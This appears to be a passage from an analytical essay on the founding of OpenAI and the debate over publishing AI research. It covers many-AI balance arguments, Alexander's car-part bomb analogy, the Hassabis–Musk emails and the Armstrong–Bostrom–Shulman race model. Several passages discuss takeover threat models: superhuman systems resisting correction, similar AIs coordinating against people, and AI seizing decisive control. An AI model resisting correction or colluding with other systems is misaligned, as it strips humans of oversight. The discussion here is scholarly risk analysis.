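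Even so, the data does not stay entirely secret. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues compared a model's weights before and after a round of training and used the difference to pick public documents that would have a similar effect, without knowing any of the original documents. A news classifier trained on their selection was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. Bostrom judged each part separately, assuming that a developer could open one without revealing much about the others, but that is only partly true for weights and data.

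## The argument that many AI systems would restrain one another

OpenAI's founders thought AI would be safest if a great many people had it, a simpler view than that of Bostrom and Krakovna, who later divided AI development into parts. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders concluded that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few under corporate control, because competing systems would keep one another in check.

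In the launch interview, Levy asked Musk and Altman whether OpenAI would be empowering a Dr. Evil who used its work. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit". Altman answered that humanity already keeps its Dr. Evils in check because "most humans are good" and act together, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Scott Alexander reproduced the exchange a few days later in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*.

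Musk gave the same answer at a technology conference in June 2016. Everyone would have an AI agent, and "the collective will of others can overcome that bad actor", according to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*. As a set of premises, the argument runs as follows:

- The main danger from advanced AI is that one company, government or person will control it.
- Most people are decent.
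- If AI is available to everyone, decent people will together have at least as much AI power as any bad actor.
- Therefore many AIs in many hands can contain a bad actor.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that Musk and Altman did not state: that people can control the AI systems they have, and that defending against an attack is not much harder than carrying one out.

### The danger of concentrated power

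Musk explained his fear of concentration more fully in September 2016, when Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, asked him what a good outcome would look like. Musk worried more that somebody would use AI badly than that it would soon act on its own. He said a well-meaning owner was no safeguard, because "some evil dictator" or a foreign intelligence agency could steal the system. But if the system is published, the dictator can use it without stealing it. To use the risk of theft as a reason for openness, the founders needed to show that everybody else's AI would hold the dictator back.

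Alexander considered how a company might gain power from AI and found no outcome as bad as human extinction. Microsoft once dominated computing with Windows, but Apple and Google overtook it. The rich might get better AI than the poor, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and the rich already have better versions of other goods. Alexander argued that a company that grew too strong would face regulation or a breakup, unless it had an AI that could defeat the US military before the government noticed. Such an AI would imply a hard takeoff, in which case nobody should be giving research to malicious people. Alexander would have regretted losing constitutional government to a secret takeover by Google, but he thought human extinction would be far worse.

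Alexander underrated concentrated power. The villains in his scenarios are companies and rich individuals, and the remedy is usually the government. He did not consider that a government might control the AI, and that nobody could then regulate or break up that government. He came closest when he recalled that the United States had once been the only country with nuclear weapons and, Hiroshima and Nagasaki aside, had mostly failed to press its advantage. That monopoly lasted four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it, so it is weak evidence about a monopoly that nobody could end. A regime that could watch everyone and never lose power would deprive future generations of much of what extinction would take from them. Alexander was right that Musk and Altman had not made a strong enough case, but he should have weighed permanent tyranny alongside extinction.

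Many people seem to fear a monopoly more than Alexander did. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, reported on nine Twitter polls by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In every poll, most voters preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. Clark called the polls "extremely unscientific". Voters were also choosing between monopoly and delay, whereas Alexander was comparing monopoly with extinction.

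### Whether people would control the systems

Alexander objected more fundamentally to the way Musk, Altman and Levy all talked about who would "use" a superintelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something". He wrote that if Dr. Evil turned out to be using one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because a usable level of control by anybody would be more than humanity has a right to expect. He gave the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally suggests driving over a cliff, despite years of improvement by engineers and daily testing by tens of millions of people. Google then corrects the program, but a system more capable than its makers might resist correction, much as people would fight aliens who arrived to repair a mistake in human nature.

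The founders did suggest how people would stay in charge. In the launch interview, which Elektor Magazine also quoted, they compared AI with email and phone apps, which people think of as extensions of themselves. By September 2016 Musk had developed this into a technical proposal for a much faster connection between the brain and the computer. He told Altman that if anyone who wanted such a link could have it, it would solve the control problem, "because we are the AI, collectively". He presented this only as the best alternative he could think of. A faster link would let users give instructions sooner, but it would not make a system pursue what they intend, and a system that misinterpreted the instructions would also go wrong sooner.

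Alexander agreed that the founders' plan made most sense if AI improved slowly and people could adjust each system until it cooperated. There would then be many AIs of similar strength, and it would matter most who controlled them. In a hard takeoff, where AI improved very quickly, nobody would control the AIs soon after the first useful one appeared. He also thought publication would help careless developers overtake careful ones.

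Even in a slow takeoff with obedient systems, the decent majority might not keep up with a bad actor. Altman had qualified his promise to Levy: "If you take it and repurpose it you don't have to share that." A bad actor could therefore take everything the majority had and improve it in private. The majority would also need enough computing power to run what it had downloaded. Rough equality would require people to share both their improvements and their computing power, and OpenAI had promised neither.

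### Shared flaws and unstable balances

Bostrom examined a stronger version of the argument, in which having many AIs makes the control problem less dangerous. If the controls on one system fail, other systems of similar ability, presumably still under human control, could restrain it. He called this "quite problematic" because having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will serve people. Homo sapiens once shared the planet with other human species, and competition among individual Homo sapiens did little to help those species survive in the long term.

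His objection about shared code is the most damaging because it implies that openness itself would make AIs less able to restrain one another. If the AIs are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all contain the same flaw, and laboratories that can use a common code base have less reason to develop their own. Suppose any design has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that makes a system turn against its users. The chance that three laboratories all build flawed systems is one in a thousand if they work independently, but one in ten if they use the same design. With a shared design, any flaw in one system would also be present in the two meant to restrain it.

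Similar systems might also cooperate more easily against people. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a later post on LessWrong, describes a future in which AIs have much the same structure, or even nearly all the same weights, and so coordinate very easily. A commenter considered the possibility that either nearly all the systems would be safe or nearly all would be dangerous. A balance among them would do little good in either case. The founders' analogy with human society is weak here because a criminal and a police officer are not copies of the same person.

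Individually sound systems can still interact badly. Bostrom cited the Flash Crash of May 2010, when very simple automated trading programs contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices. AIs that can plan and reason about one another might fail together in new ways. A balance of power might also be temporary, because one AI or a coalition of AIs could make a technological breakthrough that put it decisively ahead.

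If having many AIs did help, a single developer might be best placed to build them, since it could keep them equally strong. Bostrom noted a drawback, which is that one developer's systems would probably be more alike than those of several developers. But openness also makes different developers' systems more alike, so he could not tell whether it would increase or reduce the real diversity of AIs.

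He did work out assumptions under which the founders' argument would succeed. In this scenario, AIs of the same design restrain one another as long as they have different goals. Separate developers would naturally give their systems different goals, but a single developer would have no incentive to vary them, because an AI with a goal other than its owner's does not work purely in the owner's interest. Each developer would contribute to everyone's safety by pursuing its own ends. No AI could be strong enough to seize control, alone or in a coalition, and the AIs would compete for customers as companies do.

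Companies compete peacefully partly because a state enforces the law. Bostrom thought that without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, the world might look more like seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the great powers and human populations as small principalities hoping to join the winning side. But a government able to police every advanced AI would hold the kind of concentrated power that OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent.

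### When attack is cheaper than defence

Altman's reply to Levy also depends on how much it costs to stop an attack. Bostrom imagined biotechnology advancing until anyone could cheaply engineer a microorganism that would devastate the natural environment, while protection remained prohibitively expensive. In a world of many independent actors, someone would eventually release it by accident, in a war, for blackmail or to destroy the world. He thought cyberwarfare, drones or a technology invented by superintelligent AIs might pose the same problem.

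The number of actors then matters a great deal, because one release does the same harm even if all the other actors are decent. Suppose each actor able to make the organism has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it each year. With ten such actors, the chance of at least one release in a given year is about 1%. With a thousand, it is about 63%.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom developed the point by imagining a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. The more damage a single attack can do, the fewer people it takes to cause a catastrophe. Alexander had told a similar story in 2015, about a bomb that people could build from car parts and that would destroy the hemisphere if they made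 a mistake. In his version, well-meaning people could cause the catastrophe just by following the instructions badly.

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of the paper when it first circulated in 2018. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time. He added a comment from Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. Nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader objected that someone who steals a weapon does not pay what it cost to build.

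Hanson's evidence makes it less likely that mass destruction will steadily become easier, but it has little bearing on whether a single unlucky invention could make it easy, and Bostrom himself left open whether such an invention is coming. The need for large support teams also offers little reassurance about AI in particular, because a sufficiently capable system might do the team's work, and someone who downloads it, like the thief, does not pay to make it.

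### One decision-maker or many

If attack does become much easier than defence, fewer independent actors may be safer. The extreme case is a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom's examples in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) included a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else could qualify. A person can therefore want a singleton and still oppose a small group taking over the world. Bostrom considered openness's effect on each outcome separately, and thought it would make both less likely.

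A singleton could ban the microbe everywhere and stop arms races. It could also deal with a problem Bostrom raised about digital workers. If computer programs can have minds, independent owners will have an incentive to copy these workers until one more copy, working as hard as it can, earns no more than it costs to run. The workers might live badly, and a country that protected them by law could lose investors to a country that did not.

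The case against a singleton is at least as serious. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that when one state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run countries provide a model for reformers. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton. It might use surveillance and mind control to suppress every internal challenge, and could then last forever. An attempt to create a singleton by force could also start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

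In 2016 Bostrom nevertheless judged that reducing the chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic", and that closer competition seemed to worsen the political problem overall for anyone trying to minimise the risk of extinction or permanent ruin. He did not estimate how likely a singleton was to be a bad one, which makes his judgement hard to assess. The difficulty is clearer in his later paper, which said that governments would need ubiquitous, real-time surveillance of the whole world to protect civilisation against a technology like the easy nuclear bomb. He had also expected surveillance to be one of the tools that would make a bad singleton permanent.

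He accepted that people alive today might reasonably prefer closer competition. A future civilisation could have so many resources that even a small share would give a person nearly everything they could want. Getting some share would then matter far more than getting a large one, and a closer race would make it more likely that many people get something. This is a better argument for the founders' position than the one they gave, although it assumes that the race does not end in disaster.

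### Hibbard's case against secret projects

Bill Hibbard, who had helped launch a petition for transparency about what AI is used for and how it works, including open-source AI, answered Alexander in March 2016. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) rejected the hard takeoff on which much of Alexander's case rested. Alexander had suggested that once programmers knew the basic principles, they might reach superintelligence by adding another zero to the number of simulated neurons. Hibbard replied that in mammals, connections per neuron rise with brain size, so adding neurons may become steadily harder. He added that intelligence also requires knowledge, which a system has to gain by interacting with the world, and that this takes time.

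Hibbard did not believe that many AIs would keep one another in balance. He expected the first human-level systems to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. More intelligence would earn them more money, which would buy more intelligence, and latecomers would fall further behind. Unlike Altman, he therefore wanted openness so that the public could oversee a few very powerful systems. He expected that secret projects would be hard to hide because of their size, and that governments under public pressure would find and stop them.

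Hibbard feared manipulation most. Internet companies already offered free services and charged clients for the chance to persuade users. A future AI could work persuasion into ordinary conversation and create subtle peer pressure, until its owner controlled society without defeating any army. Alexander's scenarios do not cover this. Alexander had also trusted governments to pass complicated regulations, but Hibbard answered that complexity makes it easier for companies to gain control of their regulators. He thought only an informed public could prevent that. His example was the anger of Volkswagen's customers when they learned that the company had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did.

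Alexander hoped that a careful developer, "Dr. Good", would build advanced AI first. Hibbard's best question was, "how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" Alexander had no answer, and a secret project cannot prove its good intentions to people who are not allowed to look. But Hibbard's case supports openness about uses and goals better than it supports open code. For neural networks, open code has the same weakness as Krakovna's published objective functions. Hibbard's safeguard against misuse of published code also works only if advanced AI stays large enough for governments to detect. Independent inspectors could have examined Volkswagen's software without the company publishing it, and they could do the same for an AI laboratory. But somebody would have to appoint those inspectors, and a powerful company could try to capture them as it captures regulators.

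## The argument that openness lets the least careful developer set the pace

Hibbard wanted to know whether "Dr. Good" was really good because Scott Alexander had made so much depend on that character. Alexander thought that a careful developer needs time which a careless one does not, and that publishing AI research gives this time away. In his Slate Star Codex essay of December 2015, he described the risk of open-source AI as "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". Nobody in his argument has to be malicious. As a set of premises, it runs as follows:

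1. Making an advanced AI safe takes extra time, so a developer who skips this work finishes sooner.
2. At least one developer able to build advanced AI will skip it.
3. When careful developers publish their work, careless ones can use all of it at once.
4. Controlling a superhuman AI is hard, so a developer who skips the safety work will probably lose control of the result.
5. The jump from weak to superhuman AI may be so fast that nobody has time to correct the mistake.
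6. Therefore careful developers who publish their work lose the chance to wait until it is safe.

To argue against publishing, Alexander also had to compare this risk with the danger of one company monopolising AI, which he thought much less terrible than extinction.

### The bomb made from car parts

Alexander began with an invented history. In the 1920s, some rich and educated people fear that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world. Their physicists discover that a bomb needs uranium, which is rare enough for one country or coalition to control the whole supply. The physicists then find a design that needs no uranium, and anyone who understands it can build the bomb from Ford Model T engine parts. But unless the builder gets it exactly right, it usually explodes on the workbench and destroys a hemisphere. The elites send instructions to every household, pleased that nobody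 can now monopolise the bomb, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

The story is an answer to Altman's remark to Levy that most humans are good, because even well-meaning people could kill everyone through an honest mistake. It also illustrates how using openness to prevent a monopoly on AI can do more harm than the monopoly would.

Alexander's invented history does not show that AI is like the bomb. He made his bomb cheap, gave it no peaceful use, and assumed that its normal failure would kill half the world. When a 2015 image classifier failed, it mislabelled a photograph and somebody fixed it. A system capable enough to resist being fixed would be more like the bomb, but people disagreed about whether and how soon such a system would exist, and an invented history cannot settle that. Alexander also imagined that physicists had eliminated the need for the bomb's scarce ingredient,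 whereas AI developers still needed computing power.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In Alexander's race, Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. If the two were evenly matched, Dr. Amoral would win. Alexander wrote that people had hoped the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, which would give Dr. Good an advantage. Publication removes that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the researchers' findings while they are still testing them.

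Suppose Dr. Good's team could have a working system in six years and would need two more to make it safe, while Dr. Amoral would need ten years alone. If the team keeps its work secret, it has a safe system after eight years, two years before Dr. Amoral finishes. If it publishes as it goes, Dr. Amoral has an unsafe system after about six. But if Dr. Amoral could have done the job alone in seven years, he would finish before the team's system was safe whether or not it published. Publishing therefore changes the outcome only when the careful developer's lead is longer than the time its safety work takes. The careful developer must also be able to keep its work secret. In July 2017 Musk warned his colleagues that China would stop at nothing to get hold of OpenAI's work, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

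Alexander doubted that any careful developer had such a lead. After talking to people in the field, he thought that several careless teams were moving too fast for a careful developer to keep up without becoming careless too. If so, careful developers had little lead to protect, and publishing would do less harm than the rest of his essay implies. He suggested that OpenAI might be "an act of desperation", a gamble that help from academics and open-source programmers would push a careful team ahead. This is arguably a better defence of OpenAI than the one Musk and Altman had offered in public.

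The race also has only two kinds of developer and two policies, publishing everything or publishing nothing. A real team may test thoroughly when it is far ahead and much less when a competitor is close. It can also publish its safety methods and keep the rest private, as Bostrom later recommended. Alexander suggested something similar when he hoped that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

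### Fast takeoff and hard control

The argument depends most on the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of control. Alexander granted that openness has a real benefit if progress is slow and control is easy. He mostly paired slow progress with easy control and fast progress with hard control, but control could also be hard when progress is slow, or easy when it is fast.

If progress is fast and control is easy, the first owner of a superhuman AI becomes enormously powerful, and publishing could give that power to someone malicious. Alexander wrote very little about the case where progress is slow and control is hard, although the following decade looked more like that, with AI improving over years rather than in a single month. In that case, developers would see failures in weak systems and have time to study them, and outsiders who could examine the systems might help. Publication would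 still be dangerous, because a careless developer could use the published work and ignore the failures, but it would leave some chance to correct mistakes.

Alexander used evolution to argue that a hard takeoff was plausible. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. On an imaginary scale of intelligence with modern humans at 100, he put cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and *Homo erectus* at 99.9. A very small difference on this scale therefore separates animals that lions often eat from modern humans, who have to protect lions by law. He added that people first built a vehicle as fast as a human in nineteenth-century Britain, and took only four more years to build one twice as fast.

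The vehicle example is a good reason to think that machines will not stop at human level, but we can infer little from it about how quickly an AI would pass that level. The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks, because human brains changed little between the invention of spears and that of nuclear weapons, while the number of people and the knowledge they handed down grew enormously. This history fits Hibbard's view that intelligence depends on slowly gathered knowledge better, although a machine that can read what people have already written would not have to gather all of that knowledge again.

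Alexander seems to have become more cautious about this premise as he revised. The Future of Life Institute's repost of the Slate Star Codex essay appears to use an earlier wording, in which he says he believes that AIs become superhuman "very quickly, very dangerously". On his own blog he only asks what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy. This version is easier to defend, since even an unlikely extinction is worth avoiding. But the conclusion then depends on how likely the different outcomes are, which Alexander did not estimate. Someone who thought a hard takeoff very improbable and a permanent tyranny quite likely could accept all his other premises and still want to publish.

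### The warning from DeepMind

OpenAI hid the sender's name when it published the email that had brought the essay to Musk's attention on 2 January 2016. The 2026 trial revealed that the sender was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, according to The Verge's list of evidence, which includes the exchange as an exhibit released on 1 May. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the exchange in full.

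Hassabis wrote to Musk about the interviews in which Musk and Altman had been praising open-source AI. He said that open-sourcing was not "some sort of panacea" for safety, and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He thought Alexander had put some of the more obvious points well. He also mentioned "other important considerations" without naming them, and asked to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

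Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues six minutes later, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He accurately summarised the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for somebody unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become "less open" as it came closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought OpenAI did not have to share the science. In brackets he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

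Sutskever thus accepted Alexander's conclusion for the future but gave hiring as the reason for doing the opposite in the meantime. Hassabis had asked for counter-arguments, and this exchange contains none. Sutskever did not use the argument that many AIs would restrain one another, which Musk and Altman had given Levy a few weeks earlier. The founders had not dropped that argument, since Brockman used it in March in his answers for Wired.

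Sutskever's plan to share less as AI came closer also had a weakness, because it required OpenAI to notice that AI was coming closer. In Alexander's example of a hard takeoff, a program is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. By the time anyone noticed such a takeoff, OpenAI would already have published nearly everything that led up to it, and could not take it back. The plan would work much better if progress were slow, but Alexander thought openness did the least harm in that case anyway.

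Sutskever also did not propose anyone to decide when to stop sharing. The previous October, Altman had suggested to Musk that the two of them start a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge. Alexander hoped this sort of process existed, but the bylaws that took effect two days after Hassabis's email do not provide for one.

Hassabis was not a neutral critic, since Musk and Altman had created OpenAI largely to counter his company, DeepMind, and OpenAI was hiring from the same small group of researchers. But DeepMind could use anything OpenAI published, so it would also have lost something by persuading OpenAI to publish less. His message at least shows that the founders had heard the main objection within a month of the launch, from a competitor they took very seriously. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for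 profit business* (2024) takes the exchange to mean that Musk had signed off on not building open-source software for general AI. One word is weak evidence for that, though Musk agreed to similar statements at other times.

### Why a download might not be enough

In Alexander's story, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and "sticks them in his supercomputer". Hibbard replied that very few people would have a large enough supercomputer. He added that the first human-level system would have to use its computing power fairly efficiently to win the race, which would leave little room for a sudden further leap. Access to computing power would therefore be a constraint in AI, as access to uranium was before Alexander's physicists found a way around it.

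This is a good reply if Dr. Amoral is a hobbyist. But the careless teams Alexander had heard about were already in the race, and Sutskever assumed from the start that the dangerous person would have a great deal of hardware. The need for computing power might reduce the number of people who can build a dangerous system from millions to a dozen, but Alexander's argument still holds if one of them is careless. Hibbard relied on governments to detect secret projects, but a famous company could build its system in full view and still test it too little.

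The cost of computing also affects who gains most from openness. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its existing funding. He said that by continuing to publish, OpenAI might be "making things worse and helping them out 'for free'", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. By that December, Musk was telling OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". If Karpathy was right, openness helped the richest developer more than the most careless one. That would have eased Alexander's worry somewhat, but it was a problem for people who had started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

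Hibbard's reply is also weaker for trained weights than for the plans and code that he and Alexander had in mind, because having the weights spares Dr. Amoral the cost of training.

### How safety organisations greeted OpenAI

The first public response from the safety organisations was warmer than Alexander's and did not discuss the risks of publishing. On launch day Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called OpenAI the biggest news of an eventful month. He wrote in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) that he had been talking to Altman and Brockman as they assembled their team and looked forward to working with them. He was "optimistic" that OpenAI would produce promising research on alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), as well as research on making AI more capable.

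Soares corrected this in November 2021. He recalled his feelings at the time as "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" and said he had expressed only the optimism. He added that he had meant OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation that might do some good alignment research, not that he hoped it would do a great deal of capabilities research. His original welcome is therefore poor evidence of what he privately thought, and perhaps of what other safety researchers thought.

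In his post, Soares quoted OpenAI's announcement as promising to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", and the Future of Life Institute's copy has the same wording. Both copies date from launch day, so OpenAI probably launched with the word "safely" and removed it later. Alexander quoted the phrase without "safely" only six days after the launch, so he may have been criticising a bolder promise than the one Soares welcomed. The Future of Life Institute gave its readers both the announcement and Alexander's attack on it.

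Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has since condemned OpenAI in much stronger terms. In an interview excerpted by Quotewise, he called it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He said the founders had worried about secret elites getting AI, when the real problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing". In a tweet that LessWrong users debated in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, he wrote that the lives of the people involved in OpenAI's launch amounted to their share of its "huge negative impact", "plus a rounding error". Markowitz writes in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky realised on the day of the launch that humanity probably would not survive.

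His objection is essentially the same as Alexander's, that the founders were trying to solve the political problem before anyone had solved the control problem. But he made these statements years later, after seeing the competition between laboratories that followed, so they are better evidence of his reasons than of how strongly he felt in December 2015.

### Hoffman's charge against OpenAI

Alexander had objected to giving research away, but in spring 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman objected, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, to the existence of a second leading laboratory. It would have added to the race even if it had kept everything secret.

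He argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. With OpenAI close behind, each laboratory had to fear that the other would release an unsafe superintelligence first. Each would trust itself more than its rival, so it might skip some safety steps to finish first, and the rival would notice and hurry too. He thought publishing made this worse because it helped create more competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

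Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was yet working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case he favoured sharing the research, which would make the world richer, but he objected that OpenAI drew money and attention away from the organisations working directly on the long-term problem. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had just made its biggest grant ever, $30 million, to OpenAI. This was more than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was also to join OpenAI's board.

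Several readers rejected Hoffman's picture of a race between two laboratories, noting that Google Brain and the research groups at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were older than OpenAI. Others thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had done far more to start a race when it beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. One pointed out that AlphaGo had been directly cited in a Korean investment in AI. A reader also noted that DeepMind published much of its work and that Sutskever and Brockman had both said OpenAI would not release dangerous technology. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity" and thought that if OpenAI's promises contradicted one another, outsiders should perhaps distrust all of them.

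A race with six serious competitors can be worse than one with five, even though the readers were right that OpenAI did not end a monopoly. It is hard to tell how much worse, because nobody knows which other laboratories would have appeared without OpenAI. In the LessWrong debate over Yudkowsky's tweet, one participant doubted that the laboratories would have cooperated in any case. Another conceded that competitors would probably have appeared eventually, but thought OpenAI had sped this up.

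The court documents support half of Hoffman's account, showing that OpenAI's side felt the pressure he described. In December 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was "moving very fast", complained that OpenAI lacked urgency and wondered whether making it a non-profit had been a mistake. But the documents do not show that DeepMind cut any safety work in response, and Hoffman's charge depends on that too.

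Concern about safety repeatedly led people to start competing AI labs, a pattern that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, described to Yascha Mounk as "a competitive safety thing". DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then planned OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and a group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough left it to start Anthropic. Each group saw itself as the responsible developer, but the others saw another competitor to worry about.

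## How openness changes a race to build advanced AI

In Scott Alexander's story, a careful developer gives away its head start by publishing. Bostrom had the same worry. He argued that if developers share algorithms and code, their abilities become more equal and more of them work close to the state of the art, so whoever is in front has a shorter lead. Bostrom thought such a leader could no longer pause to finish its safety work, or run a safer but less capable system, without risking being overtaken.

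### Pausing, and accepting a weaker system

Bostrom's example of a control method that takes six extra months assumes that a developer cannot do all its safety work in advance. The method may depend on the details of the AI system, in which case engineers can invent or install part of it only after the rest of the system works. If a laboratory publishes all its results immediately and its nearest competitor needs four months to reproduce them, its lead is four months, two months less than the safety work requires.

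Having many close competitors makes this worse. Bostrom expected that with enough teams, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger group would find it harder to agree to slow down. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives a similar result. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of it goes into speed.

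Some safety measures might also make the finished system worse at its job. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A short lead would not make up for this, because the safe system would still be slower once it was running. But a coalition with a hundred times its competitors' computing power could run the safe system as fast as they ran the unsafe one. It might have to do so only until somebody found a control method that didn't slow the system, or until it had arranged a worldwide ban on the unsafe kind. Such a ban would probably require something close to a singleton, with all the dangers that would bring.

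A lead improves safety only if the leading developer uses it for safety. If that developer never meant to pause, openness doesn't reduce safety by removing the option. Bostrom's argument is therefore mainly a warning to careful laboratories.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

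A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much that cutting safety seldom changes who wins. If μ is small, a team can easily overtake another by taking more risk. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everybody's. They thought AI research was close to the first case, because organisations knew what people and money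 they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Two teams with an enmity (e) of 1 and a μ of 2, neither of which knows any capabilities, each have an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or 0.005, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is the teams' safety level. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain equals the loss when s is 1, so both teams choose complete safety. If μ is 1, the same cut raises the chance of winning by twice as much, and the gain equals the loss when s is 0.5. With n teams, the general answer is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

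If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on the size of the lead, Δ. The trailing team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. Doing so gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The trailing team therefore does better by undercutting the leader whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e to prevent this. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance.

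Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the equations give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and a larger μ make the race safer, while extra teams usually make it more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because weak teams take most of the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

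Armstrong and colleagues did not include the publication of algorithms in their model, but its likely effects follow from the equations. Only differences in capability matter in the model, and sharing algorithms reduces them, which amounts to a smaller μ. Publication may also bring in more teams. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done to change μ, because the technology largely determines it. Bostrom's later argument implies that developers can change it by deciding what to publish.

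Sharing could also make the race safer, since Armstrong and colleagues listed "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity. When teams know everything or nothing about capabilities, the risk for a given number of teams depends only on the differences in capability (μ) divided by enmity (e). If openness halves those differences, it must also halve enmity to keep the risk the same. When teams know only their own capabilities, halving both still raises the risk for two teams from 33% to 56%. It seems unlikely that publishing code would reduce enmity enough to prevent an increase in risk. Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share fully in the benefits of AI would have less reason to put speed before safety, but he noted that a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible commitment to share those benefits.

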